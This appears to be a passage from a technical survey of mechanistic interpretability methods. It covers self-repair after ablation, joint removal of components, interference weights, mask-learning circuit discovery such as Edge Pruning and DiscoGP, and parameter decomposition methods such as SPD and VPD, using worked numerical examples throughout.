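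The model may have memorised its arithmetic, but Merullo and colleagues also allow that it may compute sums using precise directions rarely used for other text. The results for facts fit a distinction between common and rare uses at least as well as one between reasoning and memory. Accuracy hardly changed for the most frequent kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies, one of the least frequent kinds.

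### Self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model as well. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of how much each layer supports the model's top answer:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with every later layer held at its normal output.
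- The total effect is how far the logit falls when they resample-ablate the layer and let everything after it recompute.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a layer can also break later layers, but in most layers it was smaller. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

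Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in every model they tried, especially for heads in later layers, but it was imperfect and varied a lot. On some tokens, ablating a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

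Part of the effect is an accident of arithmetic. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit is 15.0, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rescaling factor rises by 2%:

(15.0 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79

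The logit falls by only 0.21, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but stress that this is only a rough guide. They recommend keeping the rescaling factor at its original value during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most.

They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, their combined contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neuron has just stopped cancelling the head's output, although the small drop looks like repair.

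Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this accounts for self-repair in general. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false versions of the same statement. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal in those neurons gradually, using a dose λ:

- At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value.
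- At λ = 0 it has the midpoint between its values on the true and false versions, so it carries no information about which is which.
- At λ = −1 it has its value from the opposite version.

They measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat at first and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

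contribution = constant + γ·λ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 of these with negative slopes counterweights. A counterweight with γ = −1 and a constant of 0 contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 once the signal is removed. An ordinary ablation experiment would record this change as one unit of repair. The fitted lines also predicted each direction's contribution at doses left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of that direction's range.

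This is good evidence against a sudden switch for these directions, but the proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the straight line, all as counterweights.

Parts of a model also oppose each other when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Removing something from one layer would leave the next with less to reverse, which would soften the damage. But this can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 was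 one of the two families without the pattern.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether any large disturbance would produce the same compensation in a vision model, by comparing real ablations with random disturbances of the same size in the same place. The compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the change. The same control is useful when ranking heads, since removing a head with a large output may do damage simply because it changes the stream a lot.

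### Removing parts together

Self-repair means that a small effect from a single removal is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Removing two parts separately and then together gives more information. The interaction is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the separate damages. In these invented cases, damage is the fall in the logit difference:

| Relation between A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
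|---|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Each can replace most of the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B needs A's output, and only B affects the answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| B cancels 70% of what A adds | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the second case, a one-at-a-time ranking would put both parts near the bottom, although the model needs at least one of them. In the third, adding up the separate damages would count the same contribution twice. The second and fourth cases both have a large positive interaction, but removing B alone distinguishes them, because it does slight damage if B is a backup and raises the logit difference if B is a counterweight.

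In the models where two neurons carried most of the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing both neurons at low doses moved the later directions by more than the sum of the separate effects. They attribute the excess to the signal that one neuron still carries when they disturb only the other.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the 144 heads in GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. It takes less compute to remove a few parts, measure the rest again, and repeat, as Pochinkov and Schoots did. They recomputed their scores at each step because backups can appear, but this worked only slightly better than removing the same number of neurons all at once. Methods that learn on/off switches for many parts together can also detect groups of parts that back each other up.

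One-at-a-time rankings are still useful for finding candidates. As Rushing and Nanda point out, a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large partial repair seldom changes which ones rank highest. The rankings are less certain for parts near the cutoff. They can also overstate a part's importance, because an arbitrary replacement value such as zero does damage of its own.

### Interference between single weights

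Superposition makes the effect of removing a single weight from a matrix hard to interpret, so researchers can first rewrite the model as virtual weights between readable units such as tokens and transcoder features. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic did this for a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model had a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a context of 1,024 positions, four attention heads and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and a correction for the transcoder's errors.

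The original model has about 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection gives about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 20.97 |
| Token or position to feature, directly | 20.97 |
| Feature to logit | 16.78 |
| Token or position to logit, through one of four heads | 83.89 |
| Token or position to feature, through one of four heads | 83.89 |
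| Pair of tokens or positions to an attention score, in one of four heads | 104.86 |

The model can't set all of its virtual weights independently. For example, there are 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, direct connections from tokens to logits, but they all come from an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix that together have 2.1 million entries. Making one connection useful therefore changes many others. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because so many connections share the same space.

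Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed the effect in very small networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful connections matched across the copies but the interference weights didn't. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

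Turner and colleagues give an example from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model should predict "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone reading the weights by size would conclude that "IN" mainly predicts "utions". The model still predicts "E" because its direct, attention and MLP paths all give it a fairly high score, although each path scores a different wrong token highest.

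To find such weights, Turner and colleagues use two measures. The first, effectiveness, is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to each logit, p is the vector of the model's token probabilities, and Var_p(a) is the variance of a when each token counts in proportion to its probability. E is the average over the data. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. If the weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, which matches the KL divergence because the softmax probabilities don't change.

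For a weight that adds 2 to a single logit, the formula inside the average becomes ½ · p(1 − p) · 2². This is 0.32 if the token has a probability of 0.2, but only 0.0002 if the probability is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the other paths have already made its token very unlikely, as happens with "utions". The weight for "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN". The most effective of those is the weight for "T", followed by the one for "E".

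The second measure, helpfulness, is the mean rise in loss when one ablates the weight. If the weight adds c to the logit of token j, and j has probability p with the weight in place, the change in loss at one position is

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)) + c if the next token is j

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)) if it is any other token

With c = 2 and p = 0.2, ablating the weight raises the loss by 1.81 when j comes next and lowers it by 0.19 when something else does. If those values held every time, the weight would help overall when j came next more than about 9.5% of the time. Since "utions" never follows "IN", ablating that weight can only lower the loss.

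Helpfulness is the better guide to whether a weight belongs in an explanation, but most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so determining whether a weight helps or hurts on average takes a lot of data. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight on about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness for samples of weights on a billion tokens.

The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Further down the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, and the least effective weights did almost nothing. Size was a much less reliable guide, though it sometimes worked. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters.

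Another feature, which activates on line breaks in code, shows how individual weights can mislead even when they affect the model. Its largest positive direct inputs came from token positions, but attention supplied almost equal and opposite inputs, so the two summed to a nearly constant value. Ablating only one of them would make position seem important. Negative weights determined when the feature activated by keeping it off at other kinds of white space.

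Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective. The loss started at 3.38 nats. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. When only 1% remained, roughly the size of the original model, performance was much worse.

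A better score probably wouldn't shrink the list enough. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. This overstates the number that matter, since noise alone would make about half of the non-zero estimates positive. But tens of percent remained after Turner and colleagues excluded weights whose confidence interval included zero. They estimated that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Even 8 million is almost three times the number of original parameters.

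Those totals add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they miss the interactions that joint removal would show. Researchers also can't delete a single virtual weight by editing the original model, because every entry in the model's matrices contributes to thousands of connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is the choice of units. A rule such as "tokens that end words lead to tokens that begin new ones" could be one connection between two groups of tokens, but their expansion uses a separate weight for every pair of tokens.

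## Learning which weights and connections to keep

Because one part can make up for the loss of another, ranking parts by single removals can produce a bad circuit. Suppose a model has three parts. Either A or B is enough to add 2.5 to the logit difference, and C adds 0.5, for a total of 3.0. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the logit difference, while removing C lowers it by 0.5, so ranking by single removals puts C first. But a circuit that keeps only C has a logit difference of 0.5.

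Choosing the parts jointly means scoring whole subsets. Here the score is the drop in the logit difference plus a price of 0.4 for every part kept, and lower is better:

| Parts kept | Drop in logit difference | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C only | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| None | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

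Two subsets tie for the best score. Changing the penalty per part can change the result. At 0.6, A alone scores lower (1.1) than A and C together (1.2), so C drops out of the circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a case in GPT-2 small where removing edges one at a time gives misleading results. Removing any one of three particular edges left IOI accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is odd because the three edges form a single chain, so removing one should break the chain as completely as removing two. The extra effect must pass through other edges of the same components.

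A set of 32,000 edges has too many subsets to score each one. Mask learning therefore gives each weight or connection a mask value that controls whether it is kept, and uses gradient descent to adjust all the values together.

### Switches that gradient descent can adjust

The model's own weights stay frozen, and only the switches train. A switch m on a weight w replaces it with m·w. A switch on an activation a, with replacement value a′, gives

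m·a + (1 − m)·a′

so m = 1 keeps the part and m = 0 ablates it. Gradient descent needs slopes, and a switch that can only be on or off has none, so researchers let m take values in between and round it at the end.

The slope of the score f with respect to m is (a − a′)·∇f, which is the attribution patching estimate with its sign reversed. Attribution patching computes these estimates once, in the intact model, while mask learning recomputes them thousands of times with the other switches at their current settings. In the three-part example, B's slope is zero while A is fully on but becomes positive once the penalty has lowered A's switch far enough.

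In-between values can also leave the choice between A and B unresolved. If each can supply half of the 2.5, a mask with both switches at 0.5 scores the same as a mask with one fully on and the other off. Rounding the 0.5s would then keep both or neither. Methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

DiscoGP, a method by Yu and colleagues, adds noise and rounds during training. Each switch has a trainable number l, from which the method computes

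s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature that controls how close s tends to be to 0 or 1. The switch is on if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l) for this kind of noise. A switch with l = 2 is therefore on in 88% of training runs, and one with l = −2 in 12%.

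Rounding s brings back the original problem, because a small change in s usually leaves the rounded value where it was. The straight-through estimator uses the rounded value when the model runs, but computes gradients as if the rounding hadn't happened:

m = [round(s) − s] + s

The gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. If s = 0.65, the bracket is 0.35 and m is exactly 1. The calculation then treats raising s by 0.01 as raising m to 1.01, though m would stay at 1. The gradient is therefore only approximate, but the model always runs with each switch fully on or off, so it can't use two half-on switches in place of one.

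Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoid random sampling. Their switch is σ(β·l), and they raise β during training. For l = 0.5, the switch is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 10. On four small compiled models, their method recovered every neuron of the known circuits. They also trained masks on a 58-million-parameter model that edits strings. The circuit for writing a string twice copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the circuit for copying never wrote a string twice. That makes sense, since writing a string twice includes copying it.

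### Edge Pruning

Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, is an early method for learning which weights to keep. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method learns a switch for every weight in the attention heads and MLP layers, and trains the switches to keep accuracy high while leaving few weights on. It has no switches for edges, and it removes a component from the circuit only if all of the component's weights are off.

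Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the switches on edges. The input to component i becomes

sum over earlier components j of zⱼᵢ·yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)·ỹⱼ

where yⱼ is the output of component j, ỹⱼ is its output when the full model reads a corrupted prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the switch. Each component now receives its own mixture, so the model can't use a single shared residual stream. It has to store every component's output separately, which takes more memory.

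Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model's output, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. The target rises during training, so the circuit shrinks gradually. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching very small circuits with edge switches alone, so they added a switch for each component that cuts all its outgoing edges at once. Their switches are also random, but they stretch the range of values to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clip each value to between 0 and 1, so that many switches are exactly 0 or 1 during training.

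The method was compared with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on a version of IOI with 30 templates. All the circuits in the table keep about 3.4% of the edges.

| | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

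ACDC's circuit did worse than choosing randomly between the two names, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69 when the full model is sure of one of them. The test took its replacement values from corrupted prompts, as ACDC's search does, so a mismatch between search and test can't explain the result. On IOI with only one template, ACDC was competitive except for very small circuits. Its greedy search seems to have worked poorly when the prompts were more varied.

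The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues tried was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They trained one mask on prompts with an instruction and another on prompts with three worked examples.

| Edges kept | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| 1,041 (instruction circuit) | 79.25% | 74.50% |
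| 1,464 (examples circuit) | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| 653 (in both circuits) | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit and still perform well above chance, so the model probably uses some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of prompt. Accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit loses less than 3 points of accuracy but agrees with the full model's answer on only 90% of the prompts, so it must get some expressions right that the model gets wrong.

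Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the larger circuits. One head attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and a later head attends from the next value back to the operator. The researchers conjectured that the two heads together might compute the value of an expression.

### DiscoGP's three losses

DiscoGP trains switches on weights and edges together. It sets whatever it removes to zero, because Yu and colleagues want a circuit that can run by itself. (The 2025 version of their paper calls such a circuit a "sheaf".) The loss is a weighted sum:

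L = L_faith + λ_c·L_complete + λ_s·L_sparse

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer:

L_faith = −Σ log p_m(ŷ | x)

Here x is a prompt, ŷ is the full model's answer, and p_m is the probability that the circuit gives. A prompt adds 0.11 to the loss if the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. The target is the full model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

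The second term concerns the complement, which is the model with the circuit removed:

L_complete = −Σ Σₖ (1/K)·log p_m̃(yₖ | x)

K is the number of possible answers, two for IOI, and m̃ is the reversed mask, in which every switch has the opposite setting. This term is smallest when the complement gives all the answers equal probability. An even split between "Mary" and "John" adds 0.69. If the complement still gives "Mary" 0.95 and "John" 0.05, the prompt adds 1.52, and swapping the two probabilities gives the same result.

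The third term charges for size:

L_sparse = average of σ(l) over weights + average of σ(l) over edges

Since σ(l) is the probability that a switch is on, each average is the expected share of weights or edges kept.

After training, DiscoGP deletes components that have no weights left, then searches backwards from the output and deletes edges that no longer lead there.

The completeness term trains the complement to perform at chance, so a chance-level score is weaker evidence than it would be for a method without that term. Such a score also doesn't show that the circuit is specific to IOI, because deleting connections that the model needs for almost any text would bring the complement to chance too. The complement therefore needs testing on other tasks.

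### DiscoGP's results on IOI

In 2024, Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of mask and ACDC on GPT-2 small. They tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. Accuracy is the share of prompts where the model scores the right name above the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. Each head's query, key, value and output are separate nodes in the node counts.

| Method | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
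|---|---|---|---|---|
| One switch per head or MLP layer | 71.05% | 83.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| One switch per weight (subnetwork probing) | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| One switch per edge | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| Switches on weights and edges (DiscoGP) | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |
| ACDC | 100% | 28.8% | 2.45% | 51.6% |

The weight mask removed more than 98% of the weights but hardly simplified the graph, because the remaining weights were spread over almost every node. Adding edge switches made the graph much smaller without reducing accuracy.

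ACDC scores close to chance, but it had searched using values from other prompts, so nothing in its search favoured circuits that work when the rest of the model is zeroed. The comparison therefore reflects the different ablation methods used in search and testing, as well as the quality of the search. Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on DiscoGP, later ran ACDC's search with zero ablation, and its circuits averaged 87.5% accuracy. These circuits kept 6.76% of the edges, over twice as many as before, so their size may explain some of the improvement. Still, ACDC can find circuits that mostly work under zero ablation if it also uses zero ablation in its search.

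Yu and colleagues added a check with mean ablation in the 2025 version, where DiscoGP again scored 100% and ACDC scored 51.6%. The ACDC figures look like a copying error, because the accuracy and edge share are identical to ACDC's zero-ablation results on IOI, while the KL divergence and complement accuracy are identical to its results on a grammar task. The check therefore doesn't settle how ACDC compares under mean ablation.

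The prompts also made the task easier than it should be. All 15 templates in the paper's appendix name the giver first and the recipient second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A circuit that always repeats the second name would score 100%. When Chen and colleagues used prompts with both name orders, DiscoGP still found circuits that scored 100%, so the method doesn't depend on this shortcut, though the original circuits may have used it.

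DiscoGP's circuits kept all the MLP layers and more heads in the lower layers than the published IOI circuit. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overlooked essential components. The difference is partly a result of zeroing. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place when they tested their circuit of attention heads, but DiscoGP sets everything outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit has to include the MLPs it needs.

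### Different runs find different circuits

The tie between A and B in the three-part example suggests that training could produce different circuits from different random starts. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random starts and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For IOI, pairs of circuits overlapped by 52–64%, although the circuits matched the full model about equally well.

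To find circuits that differ as much as possible, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both score 100% on IOI but share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. They call this close to chance, but two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many.

The loss affects how much the circuits vary. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning to match the full model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 34%. When the loss measured only the task, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%. Fewer circuits can match the whole distribution than can do the task, which is a reason to prefer the first loss if the aim is a repeatable circuit.

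Chen and colleagues conclude that a task doesn't have one privileged circuit or a small set of indispensable parts. The first claim is well supported for circuits that these methods can find, but the second is less convincing. Across 20 IOI circuits trained to avoid overlapping, averaging 929 edges each, 11 edges appeared in every one. Random sets of that size would almost never have even one edge common to all 20. The 11 edges alone also exceeded 90% accuracy.

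A search within those 11 led to the three edges mentioned earlier:

1. From the input to the first MLP layer.
2. From that layer to the value input of head 10.7.
3. From head 10.7 to the output.

With everything else set to zero, this chain gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It probably works by counting. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. Here its query and key receive no input, so it attends equally to every token. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the logit for "John" about twice as much, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The chain uses none of the heads that raise the logit for "Mary" in the published circuit.

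When Chen and colleagues excluded these three edges from the search, DiscoGP couldn't find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they trained a separate circuit for each name order, which lets a circuit repeat the name in a fixed position. The three edges therefore seem nearly indispensable for the full task under zero ablation. The full model normally has the name movers as well, so these edges may not be its main method.

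### How much the training itself adds

A mask with millions of trained switches can fit its training prompts without capturing a general ability. Yu and colleagues trained DiscoGP on factual prompts that GPT-2 small already answers correctly. For prompts such as "Guangzhou is the capital of", the circuit scored 94.6% on its training prompts but 57.7% on new ones. They suggest that facts are more dispersed in the model than grammar is. If so, a circuit trained on one set of facts may lack the weights for others, and testing it only on the training prompts would not reveal this.

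Results from speech models show more directly how much mask training can build. In September 2026, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two networks that turn recorded speech into vectors. They added a small classifier to each network and trained masks for tasks such as recognising vowels, keywords and emotions. These are the results for telling 15 vowels apart with Wav2Vec 2.0:

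| Setup | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network with a trained classifier | 55.3% |
| Top two layers and classifier trained | 77.8% |
| DiscoGP circuit (3.1% of weights, 0.6% of edges) | 85.6% |
| DiscoGP circuit in a network with random weights | 74.3% |

The circuit does far better than the network it came from. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because training the switches adapts the network somewhat like fine-tuning does, and because deleting weights may remove noise. Circuits often beat the original network on other tasks too, but on keyword spotting with HuBERT, the circuit scored 91.4% and the original network 97.8%.

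Wei and colleagues point out that circuits from random networks usually score about 10 points lower than circuits from trained ones, and sometimes as much as 25. They take this as evidence that the masks recover computation from pretraining. Pretraining does help, but in this case switching off parts of a random network beat the original trained one by 19 points. High accuracy therefore can't show that the network was already using the circuit, and researchers have even found masks that solve nonsense tasks. The random network is a useful control because it gives an estimate of how much accuracy comes from mask training alone.

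### Pruning before patching

Pruning can also serve as a first step that shortens a slower search. Path patching is slow because it runs the model separately for every candidate path. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, first discard heads that probably don't matter, then run path patching on the rest. They rank heads with a formula and don't train a mask. The score for each weight is

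|weight| × size of (input on the clean prompt − input on the corrupted prompt)

so heads that behave the same way on both prompts score low. This finds heads that react to the detail that changed, but it can discard others that the task still needs. A previous-token head, for example, attends to the token before it whatever the name is. Andersen and colleagues therefore also rank heads by a standard score that ignores the corrupted prompt, and keep any head that either ranking selects.

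Pruning heads before path patching cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation needed for path patching by 60–93%, while finding similar circuits. The tests covered five tasks in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Pruning alone gave larger circuits than path patching on every task. In GPT-2 small, on a task about choosing "he" or "she", the standard ranking needed 87 heads to match path patching, and the ranking that compares prompts needed 38.

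*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses attribution patching, a fast estimate, to select a promising part of the graph, then learns a mask within that part by edge pruning. This hybrid method is 46% faster than the baseline methods with no loss of faithfulness. However, the second stage can't recover anything the first discards. Attribution patching can rank an important head too low, as it did with head 4.11 on IOI, so the first stage should keep many more parts than the final circuit needs.

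### Why a sparse weight mask can be hard to read

The weight mask for IOI kept 1.87% of GPT-2 small's roughly 85 million non-embedding weights, or about 1.6 million, and all 32,000 edges. The joint mask kept about 660 edges, few enough to draw in a diagram, but it also kept about 1.5 million weights.

Yu and colleagues compared masks across tasks to learn what the weights do. The circuits for two kinds of pronoun agreement overlapped by 18% in edges but by only 0.9% in weights. They conjecture that edges guide the task while weights store information. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much two weight masks for the same task would overlap. Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits for the same agreement task whose edges overlap by only 5–6%, so a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks differ.

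*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains masks that switch units on or off at several levels, from whole blocks to individual neurons, with a separate size penalty for each level. Training can then remove a large block in one step and still select individual neurons within the blocks that remain.

Single weights are harder to interpret than neurons because a simple operation can be spread over many of them. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs looks for one direction, (0.6, 0.8), and writes another, (0.8, −0.6), in proportion to what it finds. This is one rule, but its matrix has four nonzero weights:

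| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| To output 2 | −0.36 | −0.48 |

Suppose a mask keeps only the second column of the weight matrix, which is half of its weights. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the layer's output still points in the right direction, at 64% of the original strength, which may be enough for the task. Someone reading the two remaining weights would conclude that the layer responds only to input 2. But the masked layer computes a different function from the original. For the input (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the direction the original layer detects, the original outputs zero and the masked layer outputs −0.48 times the output direction.

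## Splitting weight matrices into parts that can be removed separately

Suppose the layer that reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0.8, −0.6) also follows a second rule, which reads the direction (0.8, −0.6) and writes to output 1. The layer's matrix is then the sum of the two rules:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| To output 2 | −0.36 | −0.48 |

The second rule contributes nothing on the input (0.6, 0.8), so removing it leaves the output at (0.8, −0.6). A mask on single weights can't remove the second rule without also changing the first, because both weights to output 1 mix the two rules.

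Parameter decomposition tries to recover rules like these. It writes a model's weights as a sum of pieces and trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few on any one input. The weights alone can't determine the split, because infinitely many other pairs of pieces add up to the same four numbers. With most of those pairs, the model would need both pieces for the input (0.6, 0.8).

Researchers more often work with heads, neurons and layers. Engineers chose those units when they designed the architecture, so a trained model's mechanisms may not correspond to them.

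### From whole-network pieces to rank-one pieces

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for other lists of the same length that add up to it. Each input should need as few of these pieces as possible, and each piece should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. They argue that the knowledge that the sky is blue might occupy neurons in several layers and still be one piece, which the model needs only when it uses that fact.

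APD repeats two steps:

1. Run the original model on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output.
2. Add up the k pieces with the highest estimates, run the network with only those weights, and train the pieces to bring its output closer to the original.

Two penalties keep the sum of the pieces close to the original weights and the active pieces simple. APD found the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but it was impractical for anything much larger. Every piece takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 pieces of a 67-million-parameter model would require storing 670 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. The gradient estimates share the weaknesses of attribution patching.

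Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from a direction v and writes to a direction u. For a 768 × 768 matrix, storing a subcomponent as these two vectors takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. However, a mechanism that involves several matrices is split into several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

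SPD replaces k and the gradients with a causal importance, g, for every subcomponent on every input. If g is 0, one should be able to remove any share of the subcomponent without changing the output. If g is 1, one can't remove any of it. Small trained networks predict these values, and at each training step SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0.2 therefore gets a mask somewhere between 0.2 and 1. Training penalises any change in the model's output, and also penalises g for being above zero. In ordinary mask learning, the learned value is itself the switch, but here it only sets the lowest value the switch can take.

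SPD recovered the known mechanisms in the toy networks that APD had handled and in two harder ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers.

### Two parts that cancel

Random masks were too weak a test for language models, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated to VPD because APD was already taken.

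To see what the attack adds, suppose that on some input subcomponent A raises the logit for "her" by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5. A decomposition labels both unimportant, with g = 0. There are three ways to check that label:

| Test | Mask on A | Mask on B | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random masks | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.7 on average, up or down |
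| Worst case | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Most circuit studies apply something like the first test to the parts outside the circuit. Labeling both parts unimportant passes this test, even though removing either part alone would change the answer. VPD requires the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, so it has to mark both parts as important.

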